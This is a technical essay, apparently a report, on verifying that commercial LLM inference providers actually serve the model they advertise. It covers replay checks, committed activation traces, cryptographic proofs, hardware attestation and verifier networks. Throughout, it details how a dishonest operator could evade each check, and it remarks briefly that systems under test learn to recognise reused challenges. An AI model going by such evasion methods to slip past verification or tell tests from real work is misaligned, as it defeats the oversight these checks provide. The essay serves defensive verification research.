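Karvonen and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they audited five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. One service scored close to the 16-bit reference, and another close to the 8-bit model it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that the operator's setup differs from the verifier's, but finding the cause takes further investigation.

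Moonshot has since moved towards helping vendors find such errors themselves. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with Kimi K2.6 in 2026, attributes many of the poor results to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's new test suite includes long mathematics problems, which can expose KV cache bugs and rounding damage that short questions miss. The full suite took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Most of the tests are public, so a dishonest vendor could recognise them, but a vendor trying to find its own mistakes has no reason to exploit this.

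## Commitments and secret challenges

A replay check needs hardware that can run the whole model. With less computation, the verifier can instead inspect a few intermediate results that the operator has recorded. This works only if the operator commits to the record before learning which parts the verifier will inspect.

Suppose the shop's operator answers every customer with the 4-bit model, and the shop asks to see the activations behind one answer in every thousand. If the operator can prepare the activations afterwards, it can wait for each request, run the 16-bit model over that one text and hand over the results. This takes one extra pass per thousand answers. If the operator has to send a commitment to the activations, such as a Merkle root, with every answer, it must run the 16-bit model over all thousand texts, because the shop might ask about any of them. Cheating then takes a thousand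 times as much extra computation, with the same number of inspections.

The operator could save some of that work by running the 16-bit model over only the first half of each text and inventing the remaining activations. If the shop opens four random positions in such a text, the chance that at least one falls in the invented half is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. But the shop also has to recognise invented activations, preferably without running the model itself.

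### A secret label for each prompt

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for platforms that connect users with small companies renting out GPUs. With each answer, the operator returns a vector of about 4 KB, which a small network computes from the model's last-layer activations for the prompt. The user feeds this vector to another small network, which predicts a label for the prompt. The simplest label records which items of a fixed vocabulary occur in the prompt. If the vocabulary is a, b, c and d, the prompt "abcc" has the label (1, 1, 1, 0). The platform trains both networks only on the advertised model's activations, so activations from another model should lead to the wrong label.

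An operator can defeat this simple version because anyone can work out the label. The operator can search directly for a vector that makes the user's network predict that label, without running any LLM. This attack succeeded 99.90% of the time. SVIP therefore makes the label depend on a secret that the platform gives only to the user. The operator receives an encoded form of the secret, which it combines with the activations but can't use to compute the label.

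Sun and colleagues tested five advertised models with 13 to 70 billion parameters against six smaller substitutes. The check wrongly rejected the advertised model 3.49% of the time on average and accepted a substitute less than 3% of the time. It took under 0.01 seconds per prompt.

The operator returns the vector together with the answer, so it can't wait to see whether the user will check. But the vector depends only on the prompt, so an operator could run the advertised model over the prompt, return a genuine vector, and then write the answer with a smaller model. For a long answer, this would avoid most of the computation that honest service requires.

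### Fixing the record before the inspection

Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, extends the record to the answer. The protocol uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. It has four steps:

1. **Record:** The operator takes the activations at one published layer and keeps the 32 strongest features, with their values, for each position in the text.
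2. **Commitment:** It hashes each position's features together with the position number, the model's name and hashes of the prompt and answer. It then builds a Merkle tree over the results and sends the root with the answer.
3. **Opening:** The verifier picks random positions, typically at least four. The operator sends their features and the neighbouring hashes, and the verifier recomputes the root.
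4. **Score:** The verifier compares the opened features with reference values from a public library of 96 test prompts, called probes.

The score measures each difference in units of normal variation. If a feature's reference value is 10 and it normally varies by 0.5 between honest setups, an observed value of 10.4 contributes 0.8. If the feature is missing, the verifier treats its value as 0, so it contributes 20. The verifier averages these contributions and rejects the record if the average exceeds a threshold.

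Liu tested 17 substitutes, and the protocol rejected all of them. Some were other models with a conversion step that made their activations resemble the advertised model's. Others had extra training to imitate those activations. The results included:

| Advertised model | Substitute | Score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Four other models with conversion | 52.4–81.3 | 1.509 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B with extra training | 4.19 | 1.509 |
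| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-2B-it with extra training | 105.9 | 1.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B with conversion | 283.3 | 1.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B-it with extra training | 43.7 | 1.09 |

The training that brought Qwen3-0.6B down to 4.19 also raised its perplexity by 55%, so its answers would probably have been noticeably worse. Recording and committing added 18.5% to the running time for single requests and 2.1% for batches of 32. Each request needed 224 bytes of extra data.

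The thresholds are less certain than the wide margins suggest. For Qwen3-1.7B, the highest score in 64 honest runs was 1.12, and Liu first used a threshold of 1.13. In 48 more honest runs with different random seeds, half the scores exceeded that threshold. Liu then raised it to 1.509, the highest score in all 112 runs, which guaranteed that none of those runs would count as a false alarm.

Liu also compared the protocol with an "SVIP-style" check that requests the features only after the answer. This delayed check accepted all 11 substitutes, while the commit-first protocol rejected them all. The delayed check was bound to fail because the simulated operator always sent the check's requests to the real model. The comparison shows why order matters, but it provides little evidence about SVIP as Sun and colleagues designed it, since their operator returns the vector with the answer.

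### A genuine record of the wrong text

Liu acknowledges that the commitment doesn't prove the features came from the served text. Each leaf of the tree contains hashes of the prompt and answer, but an operator can put any features next to them. The protocol relies on the score to expose invented features. Liu calculates that, for Qwen3-1.7B, no single list of 32 features can score below 44.24 against all 96 references, far above the threshold.

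By this argument, honest records would fail too, because the honest record at any position is also a single list of 32 features and would score at least 44.24. Honest scores around 1 seem possible only if the verifier compares each reference with features from a run on that same probe. But then an operator who recognises the probe can copy its reference values from the public library and score close to zero without running the model. The experiments therefore show that the features distinguish the tested models, but not that an operator couldn't forge them. Secret probes, which Liu leaves to future work, would make copying harder.

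A genuine record doesn't prove that the advertised model wrote the answer either. As with TOPLOC, the operator can have a small model write the answer, then take the record from one pass of the advertised model over it. On one GPU, this took only about 3% less time than honest service. Better-optimised software might save more, and Liu notes that the measurement ignores parallel hardware and shared caches. The cost of running both models deters only an operator who is trying to save money. Someone who wants to change one customer's answer may be willing to pay it.

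A record of how the operator picked each token would address this more directly. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the operator publishes a hash of the advertised model in advance. With each answer, it sends a commitment to the raw scores (about 1 KB per token) it used to choose the tokens. The auditor identifies itself only after receiving the answer, and then demands a cryptographic proof. The weights can stay confidential, so this approach could also work for closed models.

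### Committing to every layer and checking a few

A full record of a model's intermediate results is large. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to 192 arrays of 64 by 4,096 numbers per run, or about 50 million numbers in total. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) commits to the activations after every block of layers, using polynomials instead of plain hashes.

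Suppose the activations are 5, 7 and 11. The polynomial f(x) = x² − x + 5 has these values at x = 1, 2 and 3. The commitment is the value of f at a secret point, say 10, which gives 95. To prove that the second number is 7, the operator divides f(x) − 7 by x − 2. The result is x + 1, which equals 11 at the secret point. The verifier then checks that

95 − 7 = 11 × (10 − 2)

If the operator claims that the second number is 8, the division leaves a remainder, so the operator has no polynomial to evaluate at the secret point.

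In the real scheme, neither side sees the secret number, which is 10 in this example. A one-time setup publishes its powers in a disguised form that lets people compute and compare values without learning the number. Anyone who knew it could cheat by solving 95 − 8 = q × 8 for q, so both sides have to trust that nobody kept the number after the setup. Baser and colleagues use polynomials with one variable for each dimension of the data, which are faster to compute.

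To audit a layer, the verifier picks some of the layer's values, recomputes each one from the committed inputs and the public weights, and accepts small rounding differences. This takes about 12 milliseconds and doesn't need a GPU. For LLaMA2-13B, the operator's extra work took 98.6 milliseconds, or 0.97% of the time needed to generate the answer.

Auditing every layer would cost too much, so Baser and colleagues rank the layers. A statistic computed from each layer's weights predicts how strongly a disturbance there would change the output. The verifier prefers layers with a high predicted effect, within a fixed budget. However, an operator who knows the ranking can cheat in the other layers. The verifier therefore waits until the operator has published the commitment, then uses either the ranking or a random selection. Against an operator who knew this policy, the results were:

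| How often the verifier uses the ranking | All attacks missed | Attacks that changed the output and went undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| Half the time | 35.1% | 5.4% |
| Always | 100% | 4.0% |

The best choice depends on the operator's motive. Always using the ranking leaves the fewest harmful changes undetected, but an operator then knows exactly which layers it can safely compute with less work. Random selection is a better defence against that kind of shortcut.

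For LLaMA2-13B, TensorCommitments detected 96.02% of attacks, compared with 82.59% for TOPLOC, which records only the largest activations in the last layer. The difference was larger when the operator rounded to 4 bits (90% against 62%) and almost disappeared when it skipped layers (99% against 97%). Many of the other attacks were designed to leave the largest last-layer activations nearly unchanged, so the comparison mainly shows how TOPLOC performs against an operator who knows its weakness. On the altered prompts from TOPLOC's own tests, the two methods did about equally well.

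Sampling individual numbers can also miss a single altered activation. If the operator alters one activation and computes everything after it correctly, all later numbers agree with the committed ones before them, so only the altered number would fail an audit. In a model with 5,120 activations per token, a 248-token text has about 1.3 million numbers after each block. A verifier who samples 1,000 of them has less than a 0.1% chance of picking the altered one, even in the right layer. The flips of the highest exponent bit in stored blocks showed that one altered number can be enough to ruin an answer.

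### A secret projection of each weight matrix

Freivalds' check tests a whole matrix product at once, so the verifier can catch a single wrong number without having to select that number for checking. Because the weights don't change, the verifier can do most of the work in advance.

Let the weight matrix be [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and the verifier's secret vector r = (1, 3). Before any requests arrive, the verifier computes the projection

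s = rW = (1·1 + 3·3, 1·2 + 3·4) = (10, 14)

The operator later multiplies the matrix by the input x = (5, 7) and reports y = (19, 43). The verifier compares r·y = 19 + 129 = 148 with s·x = 50 + 98 = 148, and the product passes. If the operator had reported (20, 43), r·y would be 149 and the check would fail. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the multiplication takes 16.8 million steps and the check takes only 8,192. The verifier also needs 16.8 million steps to compute s, but does this only once.

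LambdaClass' *CommitLLM*, developed with researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, combines such projections with a commitment. The verifier prepares secret vectors for the eight kinds of weight matrix in the model. With each answer, the operator sends a short receipt that fixes its intermediate results, cached keys and values, settings and random numbers. When the verifier later names certain tokens and layers, the operator opens that part of the record. The checks differ in strength:

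| Part of the calculation | Check | Guarantee for the opened part |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by weights | Secret projection | Catches any wrong product, except with a very small probability |
| Conversion to and from 8-bit numbers | Exact recomputation | Catches any error |
| Choice of the next token | Repetition with the recorded settings and random numbers | Catches any departure from the stated method |
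| Attention | Approximate recomputation | Catches errors larger than the tolerance |
| Keys and values of earlier tokens | A sample in a routine audit, all of them in a deep audit | Statistical in a routine audit |

The multiplications can be exact because the tested models use 8-bit integers for weights and activations. Attention still uses 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, which GPUs don't reproduce exactly. In texts longer than 1,000 tokens, over 99.8% of the verifier's 8-bit results were within one step of the operator's. The largest difference was eight steps for Qwen2.5-7B and nine for Llama-3.1-8B, out of 256 possible values. A verifier that accepted differences of up to nine steps everywhere would give a dishonest operator considerable freedom. Limiting how many results may differ by more than one step would be much stricter.

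The routine audit is also unlikely to catch small alterations to the KV cache. An opened token's attention reads the keys and values of every earlier token. The commitment prevents the operator from changing these later, but they may already have been wrong when the operator committed to them. If a routine audit checks 20 of 1,000 earlier tokens, it has a 2% chance of finding an alteration to one token's cached values and about a 28% chance of finding an alteration to a block of 16 tokens. A customer worried about a specific answer would need the deep audit, which opens everything.

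For a model with 70 billion parameters, a routine audit of ten layers took about 1.3 milliseconds per inspected token on a CPU, and a full audit of one token took about 10 milliseconds. Recording slowed generation by 12–14%. That figure excludes the time spent building the commitment, which adds a larger delay to each request in the prototype. The operator must also store the records until the audit period ends.

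### Fresh challenges on public data

A secret projection works only as long as it stays secret. Merbaum and colleagues avoid this problem in Maverick by making all the prepared data public and drawing a new random challenge for each check.

To keep the work low, the challenge vector has mostly zeros. With 100 nonzero components, the verifier combines only 100 rows of the matrix instead of all 4,096. On its own, this would be a poor check, because if one of the 4,096 results is wrong, the challenge includes it only 2.4% of the time. Maverick therefore applies an error-correcting code, which turns the results into a longer list. The code guarantees that any error, even in a single number, changes at least a fraction δ of the list. With t nonzero components and a field of size p, the chance of missing an error is at most

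(1 − δ)ᵗ + 1/(p − 1)

The first term covers challenges that hit only unchanged entries, and the second covers errors that happen to cancel. If δ were 20%, 100 components in a field of about 2³¹ numbers would give a bound below one in a billion. A second independent check would reduce the bound to less than one in 10¹⁸.

Anyone can apply the same code to the public weights in advance and confirm that the prepared data is correct. The client draws its challenge after the results arrive, so knowing the prepared data doesn't help the server cheat.

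Maverick also handles attention differently from CommitLLM. The server streams the results of the weight multiplications, and the client computes everything in between, including attention. The client works from its own copy of the keys and values, so an error in the server's KV cache can't get into a verified answer. The check also needs no tolerance for attention, because the client doesn't compare its result with anyone else's.

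In exchange, the client has more to store, receive and compute. A laptop without a graphics card would take almost an hour to generate 128 tokens with Qwen3-32B on its own. With Maverick, this laptop and a desktop with a small GPU generated text 81 to 270 times as fast as they did alone. With the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, the laptop produced 7–15 tokens per second and the desktop 24–33. Both machines had a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Merbaum and colleagues call storage for the prepared data a key bottleneck. The server also has to run Maverick's integer version of the model, so a customer can't use the method to check an ordinary service without the operator's cooperation.

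### What a reused secret reveals

How long a secret challenge can be safely reused depends on the type of check. In an exact check over a field, a correct product passes with every possible vector, so a pass on honest work reveals nothing about the secret vector. The operator can learn about the vector only by submitting wrong products, so it has almost no chance to learn if the verifier stops using the service after the first confirmed failure.

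A tolerance makes the verdicts more informative. For example, if the first component of the secret vector is 1.37 and the check accepts differences up to 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the first number alone passes, because 0.05 × 1.37 is less than 0.1, while errors of 0.1 and 0.075 fail. The operator can measure the component's size to within about 0.1% in about a dozen verdicts by repeatedly halving the interval between an error that passes and one that fails. Another dozen measure the size of the second component, and one more shows whether the two have the same sign. The operator can then choose large errors in the first two numbers that almost cancel in the check, without knowing the rest of the vector.

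Hardt and Woodruff's result on linear sketches suggests that this kind of problem is hard to eliminate by design. CommitLLM partly avoids it because it uses secret vectors only for exact multiplications. Its attention check allows a tolerance but uses no secret vector that could be discovered.

SVIP can leak its secret even when the operator answers every prompt honestly. Sun and colleagues describe an operator who runs the advertised model on many prompts under one secret and saves the resulting vectors. The operator then trains an adapter that makes a smaller model's activations produce the same vectors. It can generate the training examples itself, so it doesn't need failed attempts or verdicts. SVIP changes the secret to limit this attack. Sun and colleagues estimate that the platform can handle 80 to 120 million prompts in total before it must retrain the networks.

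When a verifier has to reuse a secret, it can at least reveal less about each check by withholding numerical scores and delaying its verdicts. If the shop audits 300 answers and reports a single overall result at the end of the month, the operator learns one pass-or-fail result instead of 300.

Fresh questions also matter, because people and systems under test have often learned to tell reused challenges from real work. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) puts the challenge inside the customer's real request. The user adds "sentinel" tokens at random positions in the prompt and adjusts which tokens can attend to which. An operator who can't identify the sentinels can't reserve the advertised model for them.

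## When the operator also runs the verifier

The operator's own machines run the hash check on stored blocks and the checksums on matrix products, and they keep the records of block access. Suppose the operator tells the shop in a monthly summary that the engine checked every shared block, replaced two damaged ones, and served all answers with the 16-bit Qwen3-8B. The summary is useful if the operator is honest, but it gives the shop no reason to believe that the operator is honest.

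### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has three premises:

1. Everything the shop learns about the computation, including the answers and the summaries, comes from the operator.
2. The operator can write any summary it likes, whatever its machines did.
3. The shop has nothing to test the summary against. It holds no secret, no independent data such as a copy of the model, and no device it trusts to check the work.

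Suppose the operator returns an answer from the 4-bit model and reports that all checks passed. An honest operator whose advertised model happened to give the same answer would send exactly the same two things. The shop can't tell which case it is in, because it doesn't know what the advertised model would have answered. Any test it applies can use only what it received, so

Pr[test passes | honest] = Pr[test passes | dishonest]

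By Bayes' rule, a result that is equally likely from an honest or a dishonest operator doesn't change the shop's estimate of the operator's honesty. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 90% chance that the operator is honest, and honest operators report a repaired block in 5% of months. A dishonest operator can invent a repair in 5% of months too, which keeps the shop's estimate at 90% whatever the summary contains. A dishonest operator who never reported a repair would do slightly worse, because each summary would lower the estimate, to 89.5% after the first.

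Signing the summary doesn't help, because the operator can sign a false one. A signature shows only who wrote a statement and that nobody has changed it since. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) dismisses signed receipts because they come from the party under suspicion.

The internal checks are still useful. An honest operator's engine discards the damaged block, and a customer who already trusts the operator can learn from the summary that a GPU is failing.

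### Published code, audits and reputation

vLLM's code is public, so anyone can confirm that a hash check written for it would work. But the shop can't see whether the operator's machines run that code or an edited copy with the check removed. The operator can send the hash of the published code in either case.

An audit runs into the same problem if the auditor only reads the operator's logs or watches a demonstration on a machine the operator picked. Questioning the model is no better. When Cai and colleagues asked several models to identify themselves, their answers contained at most a family name and a developer. Direct questions about size or rounding succeeded less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt that identified a model as LLaMA made even the family name unreliable. An audit provides evidence only if the auditor brings something the operator doesn't control, such as a trusted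 copy of the model for a replay check.

Reputation gives an operator a reason to behave well, but only if cheating might come to light. Lim and Yong express this as a condition for deterring an operator who cares only about money:

a × p × F > g

Here *a* is the probability of an audit, *p* the probability that the audit detects the cheating, *F* the penalty and *g* the gain from cheating. If the shop sees only the operator's own summaries, *p* is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter cheating. A good reputation may justify the shop's initial 90% confidence, but another year of clean summaries shouldn't raise it.

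An operator's admission of failure is more credible than its report of success, because operators usually have a reason to hide failures. Cloudflare's account of its leaked cache pages is good evidence that the leak happened. But an operator that has published no such account may still have had a leak.

### A proof that the customer checks

With a cryptographic proof, the shop can check the operator's work on its own computer. The operator must prove roughly that "the model with this commitment, given this prompt, produces this answer". The operator still controls everything it sends, but it can't feasibly construct a valid proof of a false statement. The shop needs authentic copies of the commitment and the checking program, and a computer it trusts.

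The operator first converts the model to integers and commits to the intermediate results. It then has to show that these numbers satisfy the model's equations. Many systems turn the equations into claims about very long sums and verify those with the sumcheck protocol. The following small example uses whole numbers modulo 101. The operator claims that the formula

g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + 5

adds up to 27 over the four combinations of x and y from 0 and 1. (The four values are 5, 5, 7 and 10.)

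The operator adds the formula's values at y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 7x + 10. The shop adds the values of 7x + 10 at x = 0 and x = 1 and checks that the sum, 10 + 17, is 27. It then picks a random x, say 4, where 7x + 10 is 38. Next, the operator sends g(4, y) = 12y + 13. The shop checks that 13 + 25 = 38 and picks a random y, say 6, where 12y + 13 is 85. Finally, it calculates g(4, 6) from the original formula and gets 8 + 72 + 5 = 85, so it accepts the claim.

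If the operator had claimed 28, it would have had to send a different line first, because the values of 7x + 10 at 0 and 1 add up to 27. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so they have the same value at the shop's random x with a probability of at most 1/101. If their values differ there, the operator has to defend another false number in the next round. Over both rounds, the false claim survives with a probability of at most 2/101. Real systems use much larger fields, and a sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds. The operator uses its commitment to show the value at the final random point, so the shop doesn't need the underlying numbers.

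As with Freivalds' check, the random numbers must be chosen after the operator makes its claim. To avoid a live exchange, the operator can derive them from a hash of everything it has sent so far. It could then retry until the hash produced numbers that let a false claim pass, but *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) bounds the chance of error at 2⁻¹⁰³, which makes retrying hopeless.

A full proof, like a replay, also covers the KV cache. If a damaged block or a misdirected read changed a token, the statement about that answer is false, so the operator can't prove it.

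### What full proofs cost and cover

Costs have fallen quickly, though they remain high compared with ordinary serving:

| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | About 111 tokens per second, in batches | 18.8 MB | Yes |

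The zkLLM figures come from tests in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. Generating a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Checking a proof takes 19 seconds on a single CPU core. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which, according to Song, takes about 71 to 93 times as long to generate a proof as ordinary prefill takes. Sable and FlashProve each ran on one GPU, but the two GPUs were of different types.

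According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, the most probable next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of an answer against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts an answer that the operator cut short as if it were complete. Sable checks every token, the stopping rule and the random choices made with an agreed seed.

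FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement. A company with closed weights needs this. Each Sable proof leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal closed weights. Sable therefore suits auditors of open models.

Either way, the operator has to serve the integer version of the model, since that is what the proof describes. On one collection of texts, the most probable token in Sable's integer version differed from that in the 16-bit original at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets. The effect on useful work may be smaller, since Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

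### Proving only a sample

Lim and Yong reduce the work by proving only part of the computation. They divided Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks and had the operator commit to the numbers passing between them. The operator then proved five chunks, the two that handle the prompt and the answer and three chosen at random from the other 161. Making the commitments for all the chunks and proving these five took 21 minutes, and checking the proofs took 46 seconds. Running the integer model took 13.5 hours on a CPU for a text of at most eight tokens.

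A sampled proof covers only the sampled relations. If exactly one of the 161 chunks is wrong, a random sample of three includes it with a probability of 3/161, or 1.9%. For a sample of 20, the probability would be 12.4%. Every proof the operator sends can be valid while the answer is wrong, and stronger individual proofs don't help if the sample misses the bad chunk.

An operator that derives the sample from a hash of its own commitments can also cheat by retrying. It can falsify a chunk, check whether the resulting sample includes it, and start again if it does. Because 98% of samples miss the chunk, the operator needs 1.02 attempts on average. An attempt took 12.5 milliseconds in tests on GPT-2, a much smaller model. To prevent this, someone else must supply the random numbers after the operator has committed, and must accept only one commitment per request.

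Song's design, which is independent of Anthropic's despite its name, takes so many samples that retrying is very unlikely to help a cheating operator. If half of the computation is bad, the chance that 105 random samples all miss the bad half is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even an operator who tries 2⁶⁴ times has only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success. The design also works with ordinary floating-point serving, so the operator doesn't have to switch to an integer model.

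However, the guarantee covers only large-scale cheating. At the default settings, an operator can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% increases the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the amount of proving work by a factor of about 6.6. Even then, an operator who changes one word of a 128-token answer would stay far below the limit. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

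### From the chip's key to the loaded code

Remote attestation relies on a chip in the operator's building that the operator supposedly can't control. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. When the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. The shop sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash. The shop verifies the signature, follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's root key, and checks that the hash matches the hash of the published code. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old signed response.

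An LLM server needs hardware protection for both its CPU and its GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the engine runs in a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts this machine's memory, and the host's operating system can't read or alter it. The CPU signs a statement about the software in the machine, and the GPU adds its own report. The GPU releases its session encryption keys only after the whole chain of signatures passes validation.

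Attestation makes the published code evidence of what the operator runs. If the attested engine includes the hash check on stored blocks, the operator can't remove the check without changing the code hash that the chip signs. The shop can then also give some weight to a summary signed inside the protected region. The engine also has to verify a hash of the model's weights, or the operator could load the 4-bit model into the approved software. Attestation doesn't test the arithmetic, so a GPU that miscalculates can still pass.

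This adds much less overhead than a proof. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) summarises earlier tests on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, in which calculation-heavy work ran at close to normal speed and work that moved a lot of data was slower. An engine that keeps part of its KV cache in CPU memory is therefore likely to slow down more than one that keeps everything on the GPU.

### Whether the protection reaches the cache

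During decoding, the KV cache sits in GPU memory, and published accounts disagree about how well the hardware protects it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that memory on the H100, a Hopper GPU, is unprotected, while the newer B100 encrypts it. But no cloud provider yet offered the B100 in this mode, so the researchers couldn't test it. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that both generations control which programs can access the memory but leave its contents unencrypted, because encrypting every access would slow the GPU too much.

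Neither access control nor encryption is enough to protect integrity. Access control stops other software from writing to a block, but it can't detect a bit flipped by a fault. Encryption alone hides the contents but doesn't detect changes to the encrypted data, which would decrypt to a different value. Detecting these changes requires a checksum or an authentication tag, so the engine should keep its own hash check even on attested hardware.

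*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, says NVIDIA has published too little for outsiders to judge whether the design meets its goals.

Servers with several GPUs have a further gap. On NVIDIA's B300, a customer can verify the CPU's statement and the state of each GPU. According to *The Serialized Bridge*, the customer can't yet verify the program that manages the connections between GPUs or the tables that route data among them. The host still controls both.

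Large services also move cached blocks to ordinary memory, disks and other machines. Boot Security Mastery Conference's *Extending the Chain of Trust into the KV Cache* (2026), the abstract of a talk from a company that sells cache storage, points out that the usual startup measurements don't cover these places. The attested engine therefore has to tag each block before sending it out, using a key that stays inside the engine, and check that each returning block is current.

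The operator's physical access to the machines may be the most serious weakness. Since 2025, researchers have shown that someone with such access can attach a device between a server's CPU and its memory and use it to bypass the memory protection or recover attestation keys. With a recovered key, an operator could sign a convincing statement about software it never loaded. Attestation still makes cheating harder, because the operator has to tamper with hardware instead of editing a summary. But the shop has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the machine, which the operator is best placed to do.

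### Outside machines that repeat the work

A network of independent machines can also run the replays instead of a single auditor. The protection then depends on how many of the machines are honest.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which one machine writes the answer and several others check it. A verifiable random function, which produces random numbers that anyone can check afterwards, assigns the roles. The checkers run the model once over the finished text and commit to their intermediate results. A program on a blockchain then picks random positions and compares the results at those positions, with a tolerance for rounding. All participants leave a deposit, which they can lose for wrong or lazy work.

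Wang and colleagues estimate that checking an answer takes about 1% of the computation needed to generate it, which seems optimistic. They divide the length of the prompt by the length of the whole text, which gives 1% only if the prompt is very short compared with the answer. For the shop's 120-token prompt and a 128-token answer, the same formula gives about 48%.

VeriLLM assumes that most checkers in the network are honest, but a small committee can still have a dishonest majority by chance. If 40 of 100 checkers are dishonest, a random committee of five includes at least three dishonest checkers 31% of the time. VeriLLM therefore allows one appeal to a newly drawn committee. An honest machine that loses the first vote is more likely to win an appeal than a dishonest one, so with suitable fees, appealing should pay only for honest machines. This assumes that participants want to earn money,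 not to alter a particular answer.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a tolerance by making the computation repeatable bit for bit. Each request specifies the GPU type, the software versions and the random seed. The operator publishes an encrypted record of the request and the answer. For a limited time, anyone can have a committee of other machines rerun the request inside attested hardware and compare the bytes.

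A single honest machine can detect a wrong answer because its own result will differ. But if one machine reports a mismatch and another reports a match, an outsider can't tell which is right. EigenAI settles this by vote, assuming that honest participants hold at least two thirds of the deposits and that the attested hardware is intact. The operator keeps its deposit only if two thirds of the committee confirm its answer, so dishonest members with just over a third of the votes could make an honest operator lose its deposit.

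A referee can replace the vote. In Verde, a system that Wang and colleagues discuss, two machines that disagree find the first operation where their records differ, and the referee reruns only that operation. One honest machine is then enough, provided everybody trusts the referee.

Comparing results across machines owned by the same operator gives no protection against that operator, however many machines there are. Machines with independent owners will still agree on a wrong answer if they all run the same faulty software. They also need the model's weights, as any replay does.

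### Requests that nobody logged

Proofs, attestations and repeated runs cover only requests that somebody has recorded. In EigenAI, anyone can challenge a result, but only if the operator has published it.

The shop can deal with this for its own requests by rejecting any answer that arrives without a proof or a published record. It has to treat a missing proof as a failed one. Lim and Yong note that an operator may refuse to continue after seeing which chunks it has to prove, and if refusals carried no penalty, it could drop the requests on which it would be caught.

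Someone who isn't a customer can't notice a missing answer. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a group of GPUs ran only a declared model. The operator can supply a valid proof for every declared request and use the remaining GPU time for something else. Linking the log entries by hashes would reveal a later deletion, but not a request the operator never logged. Attested software could log everything that passes through it, but the operator may own other machines. To rule out undeclared work, the regulator would need independent information about which machines exist and how busy they are.

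### A correct proof about the wrong model

A proof can be correct but apply to a model the customer didn't want. This can happen by accident. In Lim and Yong's early experiments with TinyLlama, the conversion to integers kept too few digits in one part of the model, and the output was nonsense. A proof would have shown only that the converted model produced that output. After a repair, the converted model chose the same token as the original at about 85% of positions.

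An operator can deliberately commit to a different model from the one it advertises. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that a proof about private weights ties the answer to whatever weights the operator committed to, not to an outside reference model. As Lim and Yong put it, a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name". If the operator commits to the 4-bit model on the first day and sells it as the full one, every later proof will be valid. Attestation and repeated runs have the same limit, because a hash of the weights identifies a file but doesn't show that the file is the advertised model.

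This is easy to fix for an open model, because with Sable anyone can compute the commitment from the published weights and compare it with the operator's. The result still applies to the integer version of the model, so customers also need to know how closely that version matches the original.

For a closed model, customers can't compute the commitment, but they can check that it stays the same. An independent evaluator could test the model and publish the scores together with the commitment. A customer whose proofs carry the same commitment then knows that the answers come from the model the evaluator tested. The evaluator must also require a proof with each test answer, because the operator could otherwise provide a better model for testing than the one it sells.
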